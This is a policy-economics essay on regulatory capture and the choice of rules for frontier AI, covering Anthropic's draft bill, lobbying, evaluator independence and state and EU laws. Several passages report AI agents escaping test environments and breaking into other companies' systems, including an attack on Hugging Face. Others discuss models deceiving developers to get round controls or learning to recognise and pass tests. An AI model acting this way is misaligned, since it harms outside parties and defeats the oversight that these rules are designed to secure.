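Stigler explained capture by comparing what each side stands to gain with what it costs to take part in politics. Suppose a rule would raise the profits of three companies by $250m a year in total and cost 300 million customers $1 each, a net loss of $50m. Each company would gain about $83m, easily enough to pay for lawyers and lobbyists. A customer who defeated the rule would save $1 a year, less than the value of the time needed to read about it. Customers could share the work, but each would do better by leaving it to the others. A legislator who backed the rule would therefore earn the help of three companies and lose hardly any votes.

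Stigler argued that industries seek four favours from governments: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. He tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, and so did states where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why industries rarely get everything they want. A regulator who wants political support gains some when the industry's profit π rises and loses some when the price p rises, because customers also vote. If M is total support, the best price for the regulator satisfies

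M_π × π′(p) = −M_p

The left side is the support gained from the extra profit when the price rises by a dollar, and the right side is the support lost among customers. The right side is positive, so profit must still be rising with price when the regulator stops raising it, which means the price stays below the one a monopolist would choose. If customers buy 100 − p units and each unit costs $20 to make, a monopolist charges $60 and competing firms charge $20. A regulator who gives customers' losses half the weight of the industry's gains sets a price of about $47.

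In this theory, an accident that draws public attention gives the public's losses more weight, so rules tighten even if the underlying risk has not changed. The public may be slower to notice weak safety rules than high prices, because nobody can see a slightly higher chance of disaster. An industry might therefore win more concessions on safety than Peltzman's example suggests.

### Ideal governments and real ones

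Harold Demsetz, who named the nirvana approach, divided it into three mistakes in a 1969 reply to his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow. The first is to assume that the state would do better, so that a flaw in the market is itself a reason to hand the job over. The second is to treat a cost that every arrangement has to bear as avoidable, as when critics blame the market for a risk that no agency could remove more cheaply. The third is to suppose that people could be different, for example that insured developers would take as much care as uninsured ones.

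The warning also applies to people who oppose regulation. A list of clumsy agencies doesn't show that the market does better, and comparing a real agency with an ideal market is the same error in reverse.

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, tried to develop a theory of government failure as systematic as the theory of market failure. *A Theory of Nonmarket Failure* (1979) traces government failure to the conditions in which agencies work. Taxes fund them, so they do not need willing buyers. Their output is hard to measure, they usually have no competitors, and no equivalent of bankruptcy closes unsuccessful ones.

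Wolf expected four kinds of failure to follow. Agencies adopt private goals, such as a larger budget, and an AI regulator might judge its work by the number of reports it reads because it cannot count prevented disasters. Costs rise without improving results. Interventions have side effects in areas the agency does not watch, as when the June 2026 order against Fable 5 cut off customers it was not aimed at. Finally, officials gain power over other people and may use it unfairly.

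These are tendencies, and Wolf did not think they always made markets the better choice. A rule that achieves only half its potential benefit can still leave people better off than no rule.

### Three weak points in rules for AI

Regulators know less than developers, and many proposed remedies rely on institutions that are not yet developed. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, that there is no mature system of independent evaluators. Reporting duties can also leave officials without the information they need. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI told the European AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty legally uncertain, because it depends on how officials define a serious incident.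 Officials who cannot tell whether a company has left something out are poorly placed to enforce the rest of the law.

Rules also go out of date faster than legislatures can revise them. Anthropic's framework covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Anthropic accepts that the threshold may have to change and recommends reviewing it at least once a year. Events can overtake a rule much sooner than that, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a month after the framework appeared.

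An agency with broad powers can keep up with AI better than a detailed statute can, but its discretion also gives companies more to lobby for and officials more power to abuse.

Compliance costs can also protect established companies. Suppose a rule requires testing, reporting and audits that cost any developer $20m a year. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $20bn in revenue and 20% for one with $100m. The large company might support the rule despite the expense because it drives out the small one.

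Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

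A rule that copies what leading companies already do costs them almost nothing, while a newcomer has to build the same procedures from scratch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This is what Stigler would predict, but legislators may also have preferred duties already shown to be workable. Exempting small developers removes most of the advantage such a rule gives large ones, but the rule then doesn't cover a small developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

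### The economists' call for action

On 13 July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers published a short statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people.

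Some signatories of the statement work for the companies that new institutions would govern. ČT24's *Experti vyzývají k opatřením kvůli ekonomickým dopadům AI* lists OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as signatories, and reports that one of the four organisers, Anton Korinek, joined Anthropic's economic research team in March. These industry ties are a reason to examine any detailed proposal that follows, although the statement itself proposes no rule that could favour anyone.

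The economist Noah Smith found the statement too vague to sign, as he explains in *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)* on his blog, Noahpinion. He did not want to endorse policies that the organisers might announce later, and he thinks nobody can steer a general-purpose technology towards complementing workers. James Watt could not have known in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. This is a strong objection to choosing among technologies for their effects on jobs. It is a weaker objection to a rule that makes developers isolate their tests, because that rule requires no forecast of how businesses will use AI.

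John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, opposed acting before policymakers know what they are doing. In remarks quoted by Axios, he said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine and that those who steered nuclear power "destroyed it". According to The National's *AI poses many risks, but is government regulation the best tool* (2026), he also argued that governments that struggle with public infrastructure and basic education are unlikely to manage something far more complicated. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University joked, "I favour guardrails for the people who build guardrails for awesome new technologies."

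Cochrane's example of the steam engine supports narrow safety rules better than it supports steering the technology. Boilers on American steamboats exploded often enough that Congress regulated them in 1838. When the explosions continued, it introduced compulsory pressure tests and federal inspectors in 1852. Steam power kept spreading, but Congress was acting on a fault that everybody could see, and it did not try to decide what the engines were for.

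### Did regulation destroy nuclear power?

Regulation made American reactors slower and more expensive to build. Officials often changed their requirements during construction, especially after Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders had to redo finished work. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes the futurist Herman Kahn complaining that environmental reviews had delayed almost every kind of new energy project, including nuclear plants. The quoted passage includes no estimate of how much the delays cost.

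Studies of nuclear construction costs attribute much of the increase to regulation, but not all of it. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in American plant costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules can add to such costs, but the study found that they only partly explained why the cost of containment buildings had more than doubled by 2017. Workers at recent sites were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that construction costs had fallen over time in South Korea, which also licenses and inspects its reactors.

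The American nuclear industry also suffered because growth in electricity use slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, so the market was already failing before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The industry survived, and its reactors still supply almost a fifth of American electricity.

"Destroyed" is therefore too strong, and regulation was one of several causes. But Cochrane's claim is partly right, and that matters because coal replaced some of the reactors that were never built. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. Excessive caution about reactors would have caused deaths that never appeared in a safety agency's records, which is one of Wolf's side effects. For AI, the clearest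 lesson is about requirements that change halfway through a project. A developer can plan more easily for a known test before release than for an order that arrives three days after release.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company said the bill put the June framework into legislative language. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The framework covers only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research.

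The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

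| Feature | Fit with capture |
|---|---|
| Covers only the largest developers | Poor: the costs fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals |
| Overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Good: leaves companies with one regulator to influence |
| Allows blocking only by a court and only for extreme harm | Good, though it also protects against abuse by officials |
| Lets developers choose and pay evaluators, who need no licence | Good: rewards lenient evaluators |
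| Requires published tests and reports of escapes | Mixed: a binding duty, but close to what Anthropic already does |
| Keeps state liability law | Poor: a protected industry would want immunity |

Stigler expected industries to use the state against competitors. This draft does little of that and mostly limits what the state can do to the companies themselves. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the public interest requires.

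The draft's treatment of evaluators is the plainest example. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft lets them certify themselves, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Gujarat experiment found much the same among auditors whom factories chose and paid. Anthropic's own framework had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

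The $1bn threshold has drawn most of the criticism, including from Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which points out that the bill would leave out fraud. Suppose a model would certainly do $900m of damage through cyberattacks and be worth only $100m to its users and developer. Releasing it would cause a net loss of $800m, and under the draft no court could stop the release. But a developer as rich as Anthropic would expect to pay the $900m in damages and would probably withhold the model. The threshold does more harm when victims cannot prove who hurt them or when a smaller developer could not pay.

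The word "imminent" may matter more. A 1% chance of a $1,000bn disaster is an expected loss of $10bn, yet Commerce might never be able to show a judge that the disaster was about to happen. Hashim reports that the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

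Distrust of the executive is an innocent explanation for some of this. The Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's best models in June by private letter, and Bullock, who called the bill weaker than a rival House bill, also said that someone who takes safety seriously might limit these powers if they distrusted the executive (Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). That distrust justifies review by a judge, but it does not require one-sided instructions to the judge, and it cannot explain why the draft would also stop states from suspending a model. The June framework had mentioned a better compromise, a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it.

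Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino said that the threshold came from California law, that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and that the company would revise the language on state laws. He also pointed to additions since June, such as a provision letting a court halt a model's internal use. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI bill, had already objected that the draft was weaker than the framework. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state law only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

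Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. The draft shows that a company acted, but policy has not changed because Congress has not passed it.

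### Protection, or relief from a race

Companies may also ask for regulation because each would take more care if its rivals had to do the same, as in the models of a safety race. A rule could then benefit both the companies and the public. A developer's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of its motive. A rise in its share price when a law becomes more likely is also poor evidence, since investors would welcome either protection from competitors or less pressure to race.

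The October draft fits the race explanation badly on two points. A company that fears careless rivals needs evaluators who will be hard on them, whereas a company that wants protection from the regulator is content with lenient ones. Bullock asked whether Anthropic trusts OpenAI to pick good auditors, and nothing in the draft resolves this. Relief from a race also requires only a national minimum, because stricter state laws would apply to every developer that sells in the state and so would not bring the race back. The exemption for smaller companies does fit the race explanation well, since a developer seeking protection from newcomers would not spare them.

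Amodei's proposals of 30 November fit it much better. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that they include tests by government or licensed evaluators, power to block training as well as release, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. Companies that comply would still be liable for harm. Amodei also wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A company in a race would behave this way, accepting a longer delay if its competitors must wait too.

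A company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much would do the same. Anthropic did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, which probably set it back somewhat. But it was also selling shares that month, and a commentary from Fudan University argues that an earlier policy essay by Amodei presented early compliance to investors as an advantage. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) consider even the November proposals too weak, and one congressman wants to ban superintelligence.

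The best evidence will be the next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists give to Congress. If it includes licensed evaluators and leaves states free to go further, the race explanation becomes much stronger. If the private text is again weaker than the public essay, capture becomes the better explanation. Once a law is in force, capture should lead to higher prices and fewer new developers, with no more care than before. Relief from a race should lead to more testing and slower releases by the companies that used to hurry.

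The two motives can also coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. Legislators can change the clauses that help only the companies without judging who is sincere.

### Money in Washington and at the polls

Three of the companies with most at stake spent record sums on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.2m, Anthropic $2.1m and OpenAI $1.5m, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). These filings add up to $5.8m, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts the total at $7.5m, up 61% in a year. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap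 to different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9m in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These sums are tiny beside the companies' revenue: OpenAI's $1.5m is about 15 minutes of sales at $50bn a year. The subjects are more informative than the totals. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could help safety or a cartel. Anthropic's list included export controls and a bill to make data centres pay for their own electricity, but a filing can name a subject without stating the company's position.

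People linked to AI companies have funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), citing The Intercept, describes two networks spending on the US congressional elections. Investors and executives linked to OpenAI back Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, while people linked to Anthropic back Public First, which favours stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1m. Together the networks spent $50.7m on the primaries and about $8.5m in the run-up to November's general election. In one New York district, spending for and against Bores reached $21.3m.

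Stigler's theory explains this poorly if "the industry" means all AI developers, since the developers disagreed with one another. It explains it better if each company counts as a separate group with its own stake, and the definition of capture allows for regulation that serves only part of an industry.

The public was also less passive than Stigler assumed. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and in an exit poll 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. About three quarters of likely voters in another survey said support from AI campaign groups would make them less likely to back a candidate. Spending fell as this hostility grew, and Mowshowitz cites a report that Meta withdrew $25m of the $65m it had put into the elections.

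But many of the people who organised against data centres live near one or pay its electricity costs, so they resemble Stigler's small groups with a lot to lose. The risk of a model escaping during a test is spread over everybody, so it is much less certain that voters will follow a dispute about evaluators' licences as closely as they follow their electricity bills.

### Safeguards against capture

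Most of the safeguards in Anthropic's framework concern evaluators. They would have to disclose their funding and any shares they own, and could face a waiting period before taking jobs with developers. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no single client could reward a favorable report. Assigning evaluators at random would help most, because developers could not choose who evaluates them.

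Regulators need similar protection. Until the mid-1970s the American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split the two jobs because they conflicted. Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote American business, seek a halt. An agency without that purpose would have less of a conflict, although a new one would need years to hire people who understand the models. Banning staff from moving between the agency and the industry would also make hiring harder, since many of those people now work for developers.

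Keeping state regulators is another protection against capture, because a company that wins over one agency still has to deal with the rest. The duplication costs companies money, but Congress could reduce that cost by creating a single national reporting form without taking away the states' power to act on the information in it. If ten states each required a separate $2m annual report, a national form would save a developer $18m a year.

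Some American states deal with Stigler's problem by paying an office to represent households when utilities ask to raise their prices. The office does work that no single customer would find worthwhile. An equivalent for AI could read evaluators' unredacted reports and sue an agency that ignored them. It would need a few dozen staff, and at $20m a year it would cost each American about six cents.

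Wolf's point that nothing closes a failed agency suggests putting an end date on rules. But if rules expired automatically, the industry could let a good rule lapse at each expiry date by doing nothing, while the public would have to organise every time to save it. Requiring the agency to publish a review every two years, and to keep the existing rule in force until a replacement is ready, avoids giving that advantage to whichever side benefits from delay.

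## Choosing a rule that fits the failure

A regulator that resists lobbying can still fail if the law gives it the wrong tool. A tax on harm hardly affects a developer that believes its model is harmless, and a duty to publish test results does not stop rivals from pressuring each other to rush. The table pairs each failure with a tool that addresses its cause.

| Failure | Tool | What the tool needs |
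|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Damages, or a charge equal to the expected harm | Victims who can prove their case and a developer that can pay, or officials who can measure the risk |
| Buyers or officials who know less than the developer | Disclosure and audits | Auditors whom the developer does not choose |
| A safety race | One binding minimum for all rivals | A penalty larger than the gain from hurrying |
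| Harms that nobody yet understands | Release in approved stages | Tests that reveal the harm in time |
| Too little safety research | Public money | Projects that no developer would fund for itself |
| Harm that users do to themselves | Reminders and protective default settings | Evidence of what users want for themselves |
| Market power | Antitrust law | Cases that finish before the market changes |

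The economist Jan Tinbergen argued in the 1950s that a government generally needs at least as many tools as it has aims, so a statute with a single tool will leave most of these failures in place. The tools also depend on one another. A charge on expected harm needs audits, because without them a developer could lie about its safeguards and pay too little. Damages need incident reports, because victims cannot sue over an attack they never learn about. Compulsory insurance can help where a developer could not pay the damages itself.

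A rule that addresses one market failure can also make another worse. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, favour licences for releasing the most capable models, but they accept that the burden of licensing could concentrate the market. They would offset this with subsidies for smaller developers and stronger antitrust enforcement.

### Prescribing actions, results or management

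Suppose a government wants to stop agents from escaping during tests. A prescriptive standard requires every developer to take a specific step, such as disconnecting its test machines from the internet. An outcome-based standard sets a required result, such as no unauthorised entry into other people's systems, and leaves the method to the developer. A management-based standard requires each developer to work out how its own agents might escape, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records that an inspector can check.

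Prescriptive standards are the easiest to inspect, but they work badly when firms differ in ways the regulator cannot see. Suppose two precautions are equally effective, with the following costs.

| | Disconnecting test machines | Monitoring every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $10m | $40m |
| Developer B, which builds web-browsing agents | $200m | $40m |

An order to disconnect would cost the two developers $210m in total, and an order to monitor would cost $80m. If each chose its own method, the total would be $50m. A regulator that does not know these figures could easily issue the most expensive order.

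An outcome-based standard also lets each developer choose how to comply, but the regulator has to be able to observe the result. This is possible for break-ins, which leave traces. The standard does not work for a rare disaster, because a developer that takes no precautions will usually meet it anyway. Officials could instead require a minimum test score, such as a 99% refusal rate on requests for help with a weapon, but companies can learn to pass tests without reducing the harm. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise American emissions tests and pollute less during them, and an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

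Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that management-based standards fit industries in which firms vary widely and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI has both features. Under these standards, the developer has to supply a plan and the reasons for it, so the regulator does not need to know the best precaution or wait for a disaster. Officials can often find gaps in a plan they could not have written themselves.

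Some evidence suggests that such standards work. A 2007 study by Lori Bennear covered about 31,000 American factories during a period when 14 states required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their releases more than factories elsewhere, although the states did not require any cuts. But plans can also be worthless. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, federal regulators approved a BP plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the wildlife at risk.

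A management-based standard uses the developer's knowledge but does not change its interests. A developer that gains $1bn by skipping a safeguard will tend to write a plan that makes the safeguard look unnecessary, and an optimistic developer will write a weak plan in good faith. Somebody outside the company must therefore be able to reject the plan. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek propose a safety case, in which the developer must persuade a regulator that its system poses no unacceptable risk. They put the burden on the developer because it has far more technical expertise than the regulator.

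### Broad principles or detailed rules

Each kind of standard can be broad or detailed. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a broad principle about results, while a law that lists ten topics a safety plan must cover is a fairly detailed rule about management. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), detailed rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure what developers should do, but they cost more each time they are applied.

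Louis Kaplow's 1992 analysis of legal rules suggests a way to compare the costs. Let W be the extra cost of writing a detailed rule, n the number of cases a year, s the saving in each case and T the number of years before the rule goes out of date. The detailed rule is cheaper if

n × s × T > W

Suppose a detailed testing protocol would cost $30m to write and save $1m in legal and technical argument on each of 20 releases a year. It would take 18 months to pay for itself, so it would lose money if new models made it obsolete within a year. A speed limit, by contrast, covers millions of drivers and can last for decades.

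Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mainly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build expertise. The rules should probably become more detailed over time. This advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. A government that adopted the principles without close supervision would leave developers to interpret them in their own favour.

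How detailed a rule should be also depends on the failure it addresses. When nobody understands a harm, officials cannot list the right precautions, so they need broad principles. A safety race calls for precision, because a developer will hold back only if it can tell whether its rivals are obeying the same rule. "Take reasonable care" gives it little assurance, but an evaluator can confirm compliance with "no live internet access during these tests". Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other companies' systems without authorisation. These cases and similar incidents at OpenAI and Meta make isolating tests a good candidate for an early detailed rule.

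### Models, developers or uses

People who want to regulate uses of AI argue that the law should punish fraud or hacking and leave the general-purpose tool alone. Much of this conduct is already illegal, and a rule that applies close to the harm restricts fewer harmless activities. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous pathogens whether or not the customer used AI.

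But rules on use can be expensive when many users have the same problem. If 100,000 businesses each had to spend $5,000 checking for a fault that the developer could fix for $5m, the checks would cost $500m. Rules on use also miss harm that occurs before anyone uses the model. During OpenAI's own tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face, so there was no customer to regulate. Ball (2025) accepts a role for rules on use in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but concludes that even well-designed ones would not be enough.

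American aviation regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies, license its pilots and control its maintenance. Anderljung and Korinek want a similar combination for AI, with rules on development and release as well as use.

Laws that regulate AI models usually decide which ones to cover by the computing power used in training. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball, a policy analyst, objects that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. Developers also update their models almost weekly, and some thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from training after the main run. California's law counts that later training, which partly answers the objection.

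Ball would regulate the company instead. Such a rule could cover a developer's research practices, its security and all of its models, including those it uses only internally. This approach seems right for monitoring and test environments, which a company runs for many models at once. It is less suited to a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, but noted that smaller companies' models might need further legislation later.

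Ability is a better guide to danger than computing power, but it is harder to measure. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that models count as frontier if they pass thresholds on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. He thinks the label would carry prestige, but a developer that disliked the extra duties might still train its model to score just below the threshold, so officials would need some tests that developers had not seen.

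These approaches are compatible. A sensible rule puts each duty on whoever controls the relevant decision. Only the developer can isolate its tests, while a bank is better placed to check how a model affects its lending. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the developer may be abroad and cannot recall the weights. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) would bar American businesses from deploying open-weight models that had not passed domestic tests, and would place the duty on the deployer.

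### Who should apply the rules

A public agency can compel companies to cooperate, has no clients to please and answers to elected politicians. It can give its staff security clearances, which most private testers lack. Its main difficulty is hiring. Thomas estimates that a first-rate AI engineer costs about $1m a year, which Congress does not let civil servants earn. The total cost is a minor obstacle, since 100 such engineers would cost less than OpenAI's revenue for one day. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so an agency's rules may change with each administration.

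Hassabis wants a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's rules bind its members, and brokers cannot opt out. In The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, Hassabis says that an ordinary agency would be too slow and under-resourced, and that an industry body alone would also be inadequate. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to sell in the United States.

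Of the four arrangements, this one suits a safety race particularly well because every frontier developer would face the same tests. Hassabis suggests that the body could even coordinate a slowdown. Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls a FINRA-style body a potentially reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but says that choosing the institutional form was never the hard part.

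FINRA is a poor comparison for an AI body because it has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker has much influence over its rules. An AI body might have half a dozen members. Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry, let the supervising agency write a rule if the body failed to, and fund the body through a levy on computing providers. But if the board had 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, the industry governors would need only two more votes to win. Thomas would also require new independent governors to win majority support from the industry governors, which would let developers veto the appointment of people meant to restrain them.

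The choice of supervisor is also difficult. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the body would report to the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. Thomas replies that the SEC lacks the expertise and clearances to judge a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, although the department also promotes the industry.

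Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a larger role for private companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who signed the economists' statement in July. They argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, but that leaving standards to industry takes choices about values away from elected governments. They suggest that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, license private regulators, and require companies to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, and the government would check whether they achieved the results.

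Regulatory markets could work well for fraud, which happens often enough to measure. They are much less suited to rare disasters, because even a lax regulator could go decades without one. The government could instead measure more frequent warning signs, such as escapes from test environments, if companies reported them honestly. Hadfield and Clark themselves expect that regulatory markets will not work, or be appropriate, in every case.

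Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers, with annual audits. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to police misuse of such a general technology, partly because only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The protection would not cover a developer's own accidents, and Ball says a company whose model escaped from a test and defrauded people should face liability.

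Suppose misuse exposes a developer to $100m a year in expected damages. One certifier requires safeguards that cost $80m and prevent $300m of harm, and another requires safeguards that cost $20m and prevent $50m. Both certificates give the same legal protection, so the developer would choose the second, although the first would leave society $190m better off than the second. The commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations, but the second certifier might enforce its weak standard faithfully. To keep developers from choosing weak standards, officials would have to judge the standards themselves, and would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply from outside government.

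Ball's scheme also cannot set a common minimum standard for rivals, because any developer may stay out, and a judgment-proof developer has the least reason to join.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly addresses the government's and the public's lack of information. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. They may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

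This is a management-based standard, and the state cannot reject a plan for being too weak. A company can drop a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the law penalises developers for breaking their own plans, it also gives them a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue, so it would hardly deter a developer that expected to gain months on a rival by hurrying.

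The duty to report incidents within 15 days is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1bn of damage. The July attack on Hugging Face met neither condition, as far as anyone knows. It would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

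New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds as California's law and most of the same duties. The main differences, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and fines rise to $3m for repeated violations. A new state office can also write further reporting rules, so it could fill gaps like the one in California's definition without waiting for the legislature. Neither law lets officials block a release or sets a minimum level of safety.

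In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to adopt this template (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers there will also need an independent audit every year from 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts, and developers must publish a redacted report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). These requirements do more than the other two laws to close the information gap. However, each developer hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

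The three laws come close to a national minimum for paperwork, because the same few companies have to comply with all of them. They do little about harm to outsiders beyond helping victims and prosecutors find evidence, and they don't slow a race. They could also face a federal challenge, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois law the most exposed because of its audits.

### The European Union's duties on general-purpose models

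The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws. According to Schuett and colleagues, its main duties require developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The duty to reduce risks lets the European Commission challenge weak precautions, whereas California can punish developers only for breaking their own plans. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

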